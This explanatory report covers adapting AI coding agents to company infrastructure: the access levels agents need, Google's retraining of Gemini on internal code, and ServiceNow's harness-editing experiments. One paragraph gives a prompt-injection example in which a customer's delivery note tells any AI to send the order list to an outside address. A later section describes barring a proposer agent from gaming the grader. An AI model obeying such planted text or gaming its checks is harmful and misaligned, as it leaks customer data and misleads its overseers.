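# Whether AI coding agents can be adapted to any IT infrastructure, and what access they need

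## What adapting an AI agent to a company's systems involves

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a computer. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and calls other software until it judges the task done. The wider term "coding assistant" also covers tools that only suggest code for a person to accept. Many companies want agents to maintain running software as well as write new programs, for example by finding out why a service has slowed down and fixing it.

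Every company's IT infrastructure is its own mixture of code, databases, rented cloud services and old machines, and most of that mixture was not in any model's training data. So a company that wants to use an agent on its systems has to find out how much preparation the agent needs and how much control over live systems it must give the agent.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text, but it cannot open a file itself. The software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness comprises the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for ending the decision-making loop that the model drives. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* calls this loop the agent and distinguishes it from the harness that supports it, but then uses the two words more or less interchangeably. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes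 the company's own coding agent, also treats "harness" as another word for the agent.

Each turn starts when the harness assembles a prompt. In Codex, according to InfoQ (2026), the prompt contains general instructions such as coding standards, a list of tools the model can call, and the input. The input includes the user's request, details of the local environment and a file named AGENTS.md, in which a project's programmers leave notes for agents. The model then returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of the code for the word "checkout". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

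Adapting an agent doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anything the agent learns about a company one day is therefore lost the next unless the harness has stored it. The model can act on the company's systems only through the harness, which uses the passwords the company has given it.

### A slow checkout page

Take an invented company that has sold garden furniture online for fifteen years. A manager types: "the checkout page is slow, fix it".

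The agent first has to find the checkout page. The company's code contains two services, checkout and checkout-v2. Customers use checkout-v2, but the older service is still running because one wholesale buyer orders through it. This isn't documented in either folder, though it would be fairly obvious from the traffic logs. Both services run on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs and restarts applications across many machines. Monitoring data shows that a typical request now takes six seconds, five of them spent waiting for a free connection to the stock database. That database has two copies, one for orders and one for reports. The orders copy is on a machine in the company's basement, while nearly everything else is in a rented cloud.

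Several repairs now look sensible. Restarting checkout-v2 would drop the stuck connections and speed up the page for perhaps an hour. The agent could also raise the setting that caps the service at 20 connections, a one-line change that a competent stranger might well choose. But the database accepts only 100 connections in all, and the handheld scanners in the warehouse use the other 80. If checkout takes more, scanners drop out and lorries leave half empty. Two people in the company know this, but they never wrote it down because they chose both numbers themselves and had no reason to change them again.

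The actual cause is a discount feature that went live on Tuesday and holds each connection open while it waits for an outside pricing service. The right fix is about ten lines of code and a restart to clear the backlog.

All of this was ordinary incident response, in which site reliability engineers (SREs) find and repair faults in a running service, and very little of it was programming. The agent needed information on which service was live, which database it used, who else depended on that database and what had changed that week. It also needed permission to read logs and monitoring data and then, depending on the repair, to restart a service, change a setting or release new code.

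### Four levels of access

Those permissions put very different things at risk.

| Level of access | In the furniture shop | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search code, logs, monitoring data and database settings | Expose customer data, or passwords that someone left in a log |
| Propose a change | Write the ten-line repair and submit it to an engineer for approval | Waste the engineer's time, or get past a careless reviewer |
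| Make a change | Restart checkout-v2, raise the connection limit, release the repair | Stop the warehouse |
| Administer | Create accounts, alter permissions, delete a database or its backups | Lose the company's orders for good |

A company grants these levels through credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act on a system. The stock database will accept the right password from an agent just as it would from an engineer. Most credentials come with a role, a named bundle of permissions such as "read-only" or "administrator". An agent with a read-only role can look up the connection limit but cannot raise it, even if the model's reasoning strongly favours doing so.

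Security engineers generally recommend least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. For the checkout request, that might mean letting the agent read the logs of checkout-v2 and the stock database's statistics and restart one service, but not access payroll. The rule is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows beforehand where the fault lies. An agent with too little access gets stuck at the basement database, but giving it access to everything abandons least privilege. Some old systems make this worse because they have only one account, which can do anything.

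A common compromise is to give the agent more access to staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, than to production, the live system that customers use. The shop could let the agent work freely in staging but only read in production. That would be a good way to test the ten-line repair, but it would not have exposed the scanner problem, because no scanners connect to staging.

Engineers use the term blast radius for how much is affected if an action goes wrong. Restarting checkout-v2 has a small blast radius, since a few customers see an error for some seconds. Raising the connection limit looks like a smaller action but has a much larger blast radius. An agent cannot tell this from the command alone, because it depends on what else uses the same database. So how much access is safe depends partly on how well the agent, or whoever set its permissions, understands the local system.

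Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in text written by an outsider. For example, a customer of the shop could write a sentence in the delivery notes telling any AI system to send the order list to an outside address. The harm depends on what else the agent has permission to do. Commercial products combine the levels in various ways, and Microsoft has published the access rules for one of them, its Azure SRE Agent.

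### Why infrastructures differ

Models learn programming largely from public code, and much of what a company runs has no public counterpart. The shop's programmers wrote a private library for accessing the stock database, and its function names appear nowhere on the internet. The stock program might be in COBOL, a language from around 1960. Companies have written a lot of COBOL but published little of it. If the company once bought a competitor, it probably has a second cloud provider too, and restarting a service there takes different commands and credentials. Naming conventions also differ, so a name ending in "-v2" marks the live service here but may mark an abandoned experiment at another company. Documentation is often missing or, sometimes worse, out of date.

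Some of these are harder for an agent than others. Given access, it can read the source code of a private library in seconds and see how the functions behave, though unfamiliar code still slows it down somewhat and leads to some errors. The warehouse rule is harder because no file contains it. A careful agent might notice that the database was already at its limit and look into who held the other 80 connections, or it might ask. Otherwise, someone has to write the rule down first. A fair part of adapting an agent to a company is probably people writing down what they know, which would also help new human staff.

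### Changing the weights or changing the harness

One way to adapt an agent is to retrain the model on the company's code and records, which changes the model's weights. Google has done this with Gemini. The model can then use what it learned without looking anything up. Retraining works well for knowledge that applies throughout the company's code and changes slowly, such as a private library or a house style. It works poorly for the connection limit, because an engineer could change that number next week and the weights wouldn't change. Retraining also requires access to the weights, a good deal of data and people who know how to do it.

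The other way to adapt an agent is to change its harness, including what it can look up, without changing the model's weights. ServiceNow, a maker of business software, has worked on this approach. In the shop's case, an engineer could add a sentence about the scanners to AGENTS.md, and it would be in the model's prompt on the next run. The engineer could also add a search over old incident reports or connect new tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which an agent discovers and calls another system's tools, makes connecting them easier. If the shop's monitoring software supports MCP, the agent can fetch a list of its tools and call one that returns response times, without anyone writing a special connection for that agent. The standard covers how to call a tool, but the agent still needs local knowledge to judge, for example, whether a restart is wise on a Friday afternoon.

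Some evidence suggests that the software around a model affects its performance even when nobody is trying to improve that software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR moved its tests to a new evaluation system and ran five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new one. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in the new one. Both o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in the old system, which METR took as reasonable evidence that these two were somewhat sensitive to the software around them, including prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference. The effect is modest and these are old models, but both systems gave the models much the same job in much the same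 way. Giving an agent facts it would otherwise lack could plausibly matter a lot more.

In practice, developers combine the two routes. Raschka notes that training a model for its harness usually helps, and that OpenAI for a time kept a separate GPT-5.3-Codex beside the ordinary GPT-5.3. Either way, a fair test uses held-out tasks, which developers keep out of training and tuning to see whether an improvement generalises. If the shop tunes its agent on last year's fifty incidents, success on those fifty proves little, and ten incidents that nobody used for tuning would be a better test.

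### Three readings of "any infrastructure"

The claim that agents can adapt to any infrastructure could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that an agent can be adapted to any infrastructure could mean that it can be adapted to any one system, given enough work. Engineers spend weeks or months writing notes, building tools and perhaps retraining the model before the agent can handle the furniture shop's systems. This reading is the easiest to defend, partly because someone can answer any failure by saying that a bit more work would have fixed it. But if the preparation costs more than the engineers whose work it was meant to reduce, the claim may be true and of no use to the shop.

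A much stronger reading is any system with no preparation. The agent arrives on Monday morning, gets its credentials and fixes the checkout page. One clear failure is enough to refute this as a universal claim, and unwritten rules look like a good place to find one. (A human expert who arrived that morning and spoke to nobody might fail too.)

It could also mean adapting one agent to many systems at once, as when a vendor sells the same agent to a thousand companies, or a large company wants one agent for forty systems that have little in common. Spending months adapting the agent to each system by hand is then not feasible, and what the agent has learned about "-v2" in one system must not mislead it in another. Access also gets harder, because an agent that holds credentials for forty systems at once could do damage in all of them.

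### How far capability goes towards an answer

Agents in late 2026 are very good at tasks that come with everything needed to solve them. METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at about one hour, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year, at a little over five. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

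These figures do not show whether an agent could look after the furniture shop. METR's earlier test suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the suite's tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. It likens them to work for a new hire or a freelancer, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the code. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and the checkout request is messy in this way. An automatic check would presumably have tested whether the page was fast again, so the repair that stopped the warehouse would have passed. The November update added more open-ended work, on which the results were weaker. Newsroom America reported that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged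 none of them useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working unaided completed 79% of the company's researchers' tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. OpenAI controls both the weights and the harness, so this should be a favourable case for the claim that an agent can be adapted to "any one system, given enough work". Tasks that need access only to watch a system may be easier for agents than tasks that need access to change it. But the tasks may also have differed in length and difficulty, so the percentages cannot show how much of the gap comes from the infrastructure.

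In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam used such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to it. A specialist may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four. The benchmark-based estimates are also extrapolated from a general capability score, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

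The length of task an agent can handle depends on how often it has to succeed. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By Naam's figures, requiring an 80% success rate cuts the task length to about 15 minutes. A company considering letting an agent restart its services needs a success rate of at least 80%.

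## Google trains Gemini on its own code

Gemini for Google is a version of Google's Gemini model that the company retrained on its own code and engineering records. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google made the model and what happened when its developers used it. Few other companies could expect retraining to go better, because Google had the original model's weights, the people who built it and the computing power to retrain it.

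Google keeps its code in google3, a single repository of billions of lines. Much of that code depends on systems that exist only inside Google, such as Borg, which runs software across the company's machines, and Colossus, which stores its files. Programmers write code in an editor called Cider and review one another's changes in a tool called Critique. The training data of a model that learned from public code will have included plenty of Kubernetes but almost none of google3's build rules, which specify how to assemble a program from its parts.

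### Turning engineering records into training data

The team assembled about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from six kinds of record. The shares below come from a sample mix the team published only as an illustration.

| Kind of record | What it contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Code by Google's developers, often with a stretch cut out for the model to fill in | 25% |
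| Activity timelines | The searches, documents and tools that developers used as they worked | 23% |
| Issues and fixes | Bugs, failed builds and failed tests, with the edits that fixed them | 22% |
| Change generation | Changes to code, with their descriptions and reviewers' comments | 20% |
| Knowledge | Internal documentation, design documents, questions and answers | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Records from production, and past edits that made services faster or cheaper | 5% |

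Ordinary code is only a quarter of this data. Most of the rest shows people changing code, which is closer to what an agent has to do.

In a code review, a reviewer comments on a proposed change, for example that a function should handle an empty list, and the programmer then edits the code. The team extracted the code before the edit, the comment, and the code after the edit. During training, the model received the original code and the comment and had to predict the edit. Training raised P(Δ | C, instruction), the probability of the edit Δ given the original code C and the instruction, which here is the comment. Only the changed tokens counted towards the model's error, so learning to copy unchanged lines did not reduce it.

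The team could make training examples from failed builds without a reviewer. Cider logs a developer's editing as a series of snapshots, and the team could see which ones built successfully. In one example, the build failed at snapshot 2 and succeeded at snapshot 5. The difference between the two snapshots became the correct answer, and the error message replaced the reviewer's comment. This gave the team millions of examples without anyone labelling them. Some must be a bit noisy, since a developer may also have made unrelated changes between the two snapshots.

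The team chose the mix by trying different proportions on smaller models. After the main training, it trained the model further on more carefully checked examples. These included requests that developers had typed into Cider, along with their decisions to accept, reject or rewrite the model's answers.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on new material can overwrite the weights that its older abilities depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happened to the first version of Gemini for Google. The team took Gemini at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and continued training it on Google's data. The model did very well on internal tasks, but its scores on three general tests collapsed. The scores below are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

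| Model | Data science problems | Code from plain-language descriptions | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Continued training from the end of pretraining | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Final method | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

In the final method, the team mixed some of Gemini's original training data into Google's own data so that the model kept training on its older skills. They also started from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the last phase of pretraining. Kini and colleagues say little about why an earlier start helps. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to early checkpoints of its own Nova models because, it says, models learn new subjects most readily at that stage.

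Together, the two changes recovered 80%, 89% and 70% of the lost points on the three tests. The model still solved over a quarter fewer competitive programming problems than ordinary Gemini. The team published no scores for either change alone, so a company that could make only one of them cannot tell how much forgetting to expect.

Other tests of the final model look better. It scored 5% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, but 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The paper describes the differences on expert-level tests as marginal, which seems generous for a 16% drop. More surprisingly, the model beat ordinary Gemini by only 4% and 5% on Google's two internal coding benchmarks, despite training on a trillion tokens of Google's own data. The paper reports that tests which run the code often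 failed to reflect what satisfied developers, so the researchers also measured live use.

### Trouble with routing and tool calls

Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Designers normally balance the load across the experts. Google's internal code is much more uniform than general web text, and the router sent far too much of it to the same experts, which couldn't handle the load and dropped many tokens. Test scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the training run, and the team had to customise the routing before training could work properly. The paper doesn't explain how to do this, so another company would have to develop its own method.

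A second problem came from synthetic training data. For old changes in the repository, the team generated plausible steps a developer might have taken, such as searching the code, opening files and reasoning about what to do. It added these to the main training to improve the model's reasoning, but the model got worse at calling tools, which would be a serious fault in an agent. The model had apparently picked up a wordy style that clashed with the exact syntax a tool call needs.

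The team also had trouble when it used its own data formats. The model did worse after the later stage of training until the team switched to the format of Gemini's original training data. Google's engineers could look up that format, but outsiders often can't.

### Seven working days with 29,000 developers

In September 2025 the team ran a blind, randomised experiment with 29,000 developers at Google. Some got Gemini for Google and the others got ordinary Gemini, mostly as a coding agent in their editors. The team analysed data from seven full working days.

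With the retrained model, the mean number of iterations per turn fell by 23%, which Kini and colleagues take to mean that developers needed fewer exchanges to get what they wanted. Developers accepted about 4.5% more of the code the model proposed, and the code they accepted was about 17% more likely to survive into the final submitted change. The number of submitted changes that used the agent rose by 11–14%.

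This is strong evidence that retraining helped. The sample is large, developers were randomly assigned a model, and both groups seem to have used the same software around it, so the weights should account for the difference. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because the paper gives only relative changes and doesn't show whether code that survived into a submitted change later caused a fault in production. The blinding also seems to have weakened, since developers in the control group complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. They had evidently been using it already, so part of what they missed may have been its familiarity.

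Ordinary Gemini had the most visible trouble with internal build rules and imports, the lines that tell a program which libraries to load. A company might be able to supply this knowledge without training a model on its own code.

The experiment compared versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 was already out when the team wrote the paper, but the team's internal test data was most complete for 2.5. The paper has no data on whether a stronger model would benefit as much from retraining. It might need retraining less, because it can work out more of the local conventions from the surrounding code.

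Google also uses the retrained model for large maintenance jobs. In one, it helped move 5,359 test files from an old testing framework to a newer one in three months, and developers committed about 87% of its code without changes. In another, a system called ECO looks for wasteful code, has the model write a more efficient version, checks the result and sends it to a person for review. ECO has put over 6,400 changes into production with a success rate above 99.5%. The paper doesn't compare these results with ordinary Gemini's. In both jobs the model only proposed changes, and in none of the uses the paper describes does it restart services or alter live settings by itself.

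### Retraining against looking things up

The usual alternative to retraining is retrieval, in which the harness searches the private code for each request and adds what it finds to the prompt. Kini and colleagues call the results of retrieval "quite mixed" but, citing brevity, give no quantitative comparison. This is the paper's biggest gap for a company deciding where to spend its money, because the company could build a search tool in a few weeks and would want to know how much of the 17% that tool would have delivered.

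Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM (2026) made the comparison on a smaller scale in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. They worked with two private repositories. One was a database product with 13 million lines of C and C++, and the other was a facilities-management product with 1.3 million lines of Java. The task was code completion, in which a developer presses a key, without typing a request, and the model finishes the code at the cursor.

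A semantic scope is a stretch of code that forms one unit of meaning, such as the body of a loop or the arguments of a function call. The researchers' software split each repository into at least 200,000 pairs, each containing a scope and the code before it. In fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, two models with 8 billion parameters learned from these pairs to write the scope and stop there. For retrieval, the researchers put the pairs in a searchable database and added the closest few matches to the untuned models' prompts. Both methods used the same information, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

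The researchers scored each answer by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the right one. They used 173 tests for one repository and 156 for the other, all from files kept out of training. They had found it essential to hold back whole files, because a model trained on other parts of the same file scored better than developers' experience justified.

For function calls in the database product, IBM's own Granite model scored 9,834 edits with no help, 9,560 with retrieval and 45 with fine-tuning. The enormous gap is mostly about knowing when to stop. The untuned models finished the call and went on writing, and a harness could presumably have cut them off at the closing bracket. A second measure, which counts only the best opening stretch of each answer, removes this effect. On that measure function calls needed 82 edits with retrieval and 42 with fine-tuning, still a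 clear difference. But of twelve combinations of repository and type of scope, fine-tuned Granite won eight and retrieval won four. (One of the eight relies on a retrieval score identical to the one in the row above it, which may be a misprint.)

Fine-tuning also made a small model competitive with much larger ones. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS took at least 30 seconds to complete a logging call in the database product's house style, and got three of the required arguments right. The fine-tuned Granite gave usable values for every required argument in about a second. Developers disliked waiting more than a couple of seconds for a completion.

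Finkler and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats retrieval. That seems right for quick completions by small models but is less clear for agents, which they left to future work. Their retrieval was a single lookup, whereas an agent can search, read what it finds and search again. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports figures from C3 AI, a software company whose private "Type System" does not appear in public training data. Retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60%, although responses took roughly two minutes. C3 AI trained its own model anyway and has an interest in showing that this was necessary, but its figures suggest that a single lookup greatly understates what retrieval can do.

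Other comparisons give no stable ranking:

- Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026), in *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*, tested models of about a billion parameters on public Python libraries. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It won most of the tests, but retrieval narrowly won one on general Python, by 39.6% to 38.4%.
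- For finding security flaws in code, *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash after fine-tuning did slightly worse than a model given two retrieved examples. CodeBERT, an open model, did best of all after fine-tuning.
- *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025) covers retrieval on the private code of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Simple word matching worked well with all the models, and matching by meaning helped more as the models became more capable.

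If the WeChat pattern holds generally, results from 8-billion-parameter models would understate how well retrieval works with the strongest ones.

Retrieval has a weakness specific to private code. When a search misses part of a well-known public library, the model may remember that part from training. *RCL* (2026) points out that the model has no such memory of private code. The paper proposes adding a step in which the system checks the search results before writing code. If they look insufficient, the system searches again or passes the question to a person.

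A company can also combine retraining with retrieval, or leave the weights alone and improve the harness, as ServiceNow has done.

### What a bank or a hospital would need

Kini and colleagues say other organisations can apply their method to any capable model, but they tested it only on Gemini. They did not try open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because these didn't fit Google's training systems and partly because of Google's rules on the use of internal code.

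Data is likely to be the first obstacle. At Google, programmers do their work in internal tools that record it in great detail. A bank probably has its source code, a history of changes and some review comments, but it is much less likely to have years of snapshots from its programmers' editors. It would also have far less material. At a rough ten tokens a line, the 13 million lines of IBM's database product come to about 130 million tokens, several thousand times fewer than Google used. Old versions and support tickets would add to that, though hardly enough to close the gap. The IBM results suggest that this is still enough to teach a small model a house style. (If the bank's main programs are in COBOL, the base model will also know less about the language to begin with.)

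Unlike Google, a hospital typically buys its main software, so the supplier has the source code. The hospital has settings, scripts that connect one system to another, and records full of patients' details. It may have very little to train a model on, and the supplier is better placed to do the training.

The best public evidence on cost comes from law rather than code. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, mainly for legal and tax work. The final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, most of it for research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. The technical team had at most three dozen people and used at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time. According to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson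 1.0 Small*, a version with 35 billion parameters took 35,207 chip-hours, or about four days on all 368 chips. A large bank could afford any of this, but finding the people might be harder. Lorica notes that Thomson Reuters could also call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts.

Thomson Reuters also had trouble with forgetting. It first tried LoRA on commercial models, which improved the target tasks but damaged others. The full retraining largely avoided this, but the large model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Most of the drop seems to have come before the legal training, since a version with adjusted values had already fallen to 40.9 without it. A bank would presumably train on code and might do better on coding, but it would still need to test everything else the model does to find out what had got worse.

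Model weights have become easier to access. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) reports that companies may run, modify and fine-tune it for free. Many of the other strong open models are Chinese, which may matter to a bank or hospital in the United States. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that a congressional commission advised Congress in November to restrict new US uses of such models in critical infrastructure unless they have independently evaluated safeguards, though this is not yet a rule.

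Open weights alone are not enough to copy Google's method, because Google's fix for forgetting also used earlier checkpoints and training data, which developers usually don't release. Thomson Reuters' work shows that a good team can adapt a finished model without them. Ergo is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a company that trains it on a narrow set of code might have the same routing problems Google had.

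Some services now offer the missing pieces. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that gives customers early, middle and late checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's. It launched in December 2025 at $100,000 a year, according to a CNBC report that Lorica links to. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers would begin with Nova 2 Lite, the smallest model in the range. The French company Mistral followed in March 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Forge* describes training on a customer's code and documents at every stage from pretraining onwards, and lists the chip-equipment maker ASML and the telecoms company Ericsson among Mistral's partners.

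Independent results from these services are scarce. On AWS's product page, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries states that a version of Nova 2 Lite trained on its private code beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code. If so, a company without an AI laboratory can benefit from retraining a model. But this is a customer's testimonial on the seller's page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from 2025, and nothing on the page indicates whether Claude could search the same code.

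A regulated company may not be free to use an outside service. GitLab (2026), which sells software for managing code, points out that sending source code to an AI provider can breach contracts, data-protection law and industry rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, makes financial firms responsible for risks from their suppliers. Running a model in-house avoids this problem, but the company then needs scarce chips and a team to operate them, and GitLab says its model will usually be months behind the best ones. GitLab was advertising an encrypted alternative, so it had reason to stress these difficulties, but the delay is real. C3 AI has repeated its training for five generations of open models, and a bank would have to plan for something similar.

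A large bank could probably use a scaled-down version of Google's method. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how well an agent with good search tools already handles the bank's code, which the bank can test cheaply before training anything.

Retraining also makes access harder to control than retrieval does. With retrieval, a harness can check a person's role before it fetches a file. Once a model has trained on that file, it may repeat parts of it to anyone who can use the model. A bank could leave sensitive records out of the training data, but it would lose some of the benefit. It could also train separate models for separate departments, but that would cost more. Deleting an old password from a log is easy, but removing it from the weights of a model trained on that log is much harder, so the safe course is to change the password.

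## ServiceNow rewrites the software around the model

In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name, built at ServiceNow, in which one AI agent edits the harness of another. They tested it in three environments and, unlike Google's team, did not change the model's weights. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gains can't have come from a stronger model editing a weaker one's harness.

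The work started from Stirrup, a lightweight open-source harness from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The editing agent, called the proposer in the paper, could change nearly everything in the harness, including its instructions, its tools, the code that prepares each tool call and its rules for when to stop.

### One change at a time

The loop begins with a baseline run: the agent attempts the tasks with the unmodified harness. The proposer then reads the harness's code and the traces of those attempts, which record the agent's tool calls and their results. It looks for a recurring failure and writes one limited change to address it, such as correcting a tool's description.

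Running a whole set of tasks is slow and costs money, so the loop first tries to reject bad changes with smaller checks. A validator confirms that the change touches only permitted files, that the code still loads and that the agent can complete a single task. The proposer also picks one failed task that the change should help the agent complete. If the agent still fails it, the loop discards the change.

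The loop tests each surviving change on a set of tasks the proposer has never seen. It keeps the change if the average score rises, or if the score ties and the agent passes more of the individual checks. Otherwise it restores the previous harness. After each success, the agent reruns the visible tasks and the proposer works from the new traces. The proposer also gets a ledger of earlier attempts, including failures, which should stop it from trying the same bad idea twice.

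This procedure is a form of hill climbing. A known weakness is that it rejects changes that help only in combination, because each fails when tried alone. For the service-desk tests, the researchers therefore began with a tree search, which keeps several versions of the harness and can merge two of them, and then ran hill climbing from the best version. The tree search produced eight accepted changes and hill climbing added four, but these counts don't show which method is better because hill climbing came second.

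### Keeping test tasks away from the proposer

An agent that reads failed attempts could easily write a harness that suits only those tasks. To guard against this, the researchers first dropped tasks whose results they couldn't reproduce. They then set aside part of the benchmark, typically about half, for the editing process and split that part in two.

| Set | What the proposer sees | What the set is for |
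|---|---|---|
| Search tasks | Full traces and results | Finding failures to fix |
| Selection tasks | No tasks, traces or individual results | Deciding whether to keep a change |
| Held-out tasks | Nothing | Measuring the finished harness |

The selection tasks alone would not give a fair final score. After dozens of attempts, some changes will pass by luck, and the loop keeps exactly those. The held-out tasks play no part in any decision, so they are the ones to look at. (The paper leaves open whether every run had a selection set.)

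A small random sample might miss a whole type of failure, so the researchers sorted tasks by how the agent had failed at baseline, for example by choosing the wrong tool or stopping too early. They then matched the search and selection sets on failure type and score. They also barred the proposer from writing code that recognised a particular task, storing answers, or copying the grader's checks into the agent's instructions.

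### Faults, service tickets and finance

The first test environment comes from IBM's ITBench benchmark and has 40 faults in a demonstration application that runs on Kubernetes. The agent receives a recorded snapshot of each incident, with alerts, events, performance data and a map of which service depends on which, and must name the components that caused it. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) walks through one of the public tasks, in which users get errors from the application's front end. The alerts show when the trouble began, and the traces and logs narrow the problem to traffic reaching the front end. The configuration files then reveal the correct answer, a network policy that blocks all of the front end's ports, which the agent must identify by name.

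An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for the attempt. If it finds them all, its score is

true causes named ÷ all components named

so an agent that names the network policy and one innocent service gets 50%. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) adds that something further upstream, such as the tool that injected the fault, counts as innocent.

The second environment is the service-desk part of *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which ServiceNow itself developed. Specialists wrote its tasks for simulated company systems, and database queries that check the final state of the records. StarHarness used 103 tasks on matters such as incidents, changes and user accounts. The agent gets the right tools for each task from the start, so it only has to use them properly.

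Grading is all or nothing. In a sample task from Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), the agent must prepare for an audit by creating a shared folder with four documents and marking two incidents as resolved but not closed. An agent that closes the incidents scores zero, even if it sets up the folder correctly.

The third environment was AutomationBench, from the workflow company Zapier. StarHarness used the benchmark's 100 public finance tasks, spread over 47 simulated web applications. Agents in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) have to search about 500 endpoints, the addresses where applications accept requests, to find the ones they need. Many tasks also depend on a company policy stored somewhere in the system. In one example, two meetings clash, and a spreadsheet contains the rule for which one takes priority. The agent has to find the rule, relabel the other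 meeting and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers.

For these tasks, StarHarness's score is the share of objectives the agent achieved. A task scores zero if the agent breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. This is more lenient than Shepard and Salimans's own scoring, which gives no credit for an unfinished task.

### GPT-5.4 before and after

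| | Kubernetes faults | Service desk | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Score with the default harness | 40.0% | 23.3% | 57.1% |
| Score with the edited harness | 75.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% |
| Gain on tasks used for editing | 45.0 points | 22.0 points | 23.0 points |
| Gain on held-out tasks | 31.7 points | 15.1 points | 29.3 points |
| Cost per task | $3.26 to $2.70 | $1.23 to $0.58 | $0.14 to $0.10 |

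These are large gains for so few edits, and most of the improvement carried over to tasks the proposer had never seen. In finance, the gain was larger on those held-out tasks than on the ones it had seen. But the task sets are small. If about half of the 103 service-desk tasks were held out, a gain of 15.1 points is roughly eight more tasks, and another run could easily give six or ten.

The agent also became cheaper to run because it wasted fewer steps. On the service desk, it went from about 18 turns per task to 10, and from 30 tool calls to 17. These savings don't include the cost of the search that produced the harness. That search has to run the agent on many tasks for every serious candidate. *Turbo Harness* (2026) calls such searches expensive and proposes reusing their records to adjust the finished harness to each new task.

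Esakkiraja and colleagues then used the edited harnesses with other models without changing the harnesses further. The Qwen models have 27 billion parameters and come from the same open-weight family that Thomson Reuters retrained.

| Model | Kubernetes faults | Service desk | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% to 79.4% | 13.6% to 31.1% | 29.6% to 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% to 78.7% | 37.8% to 48.5% | 59.6% to 84.9% |
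| Qwen | 25.6% to 70.0% | 18.2% to 38.8% | 48.2% to 75.5% |

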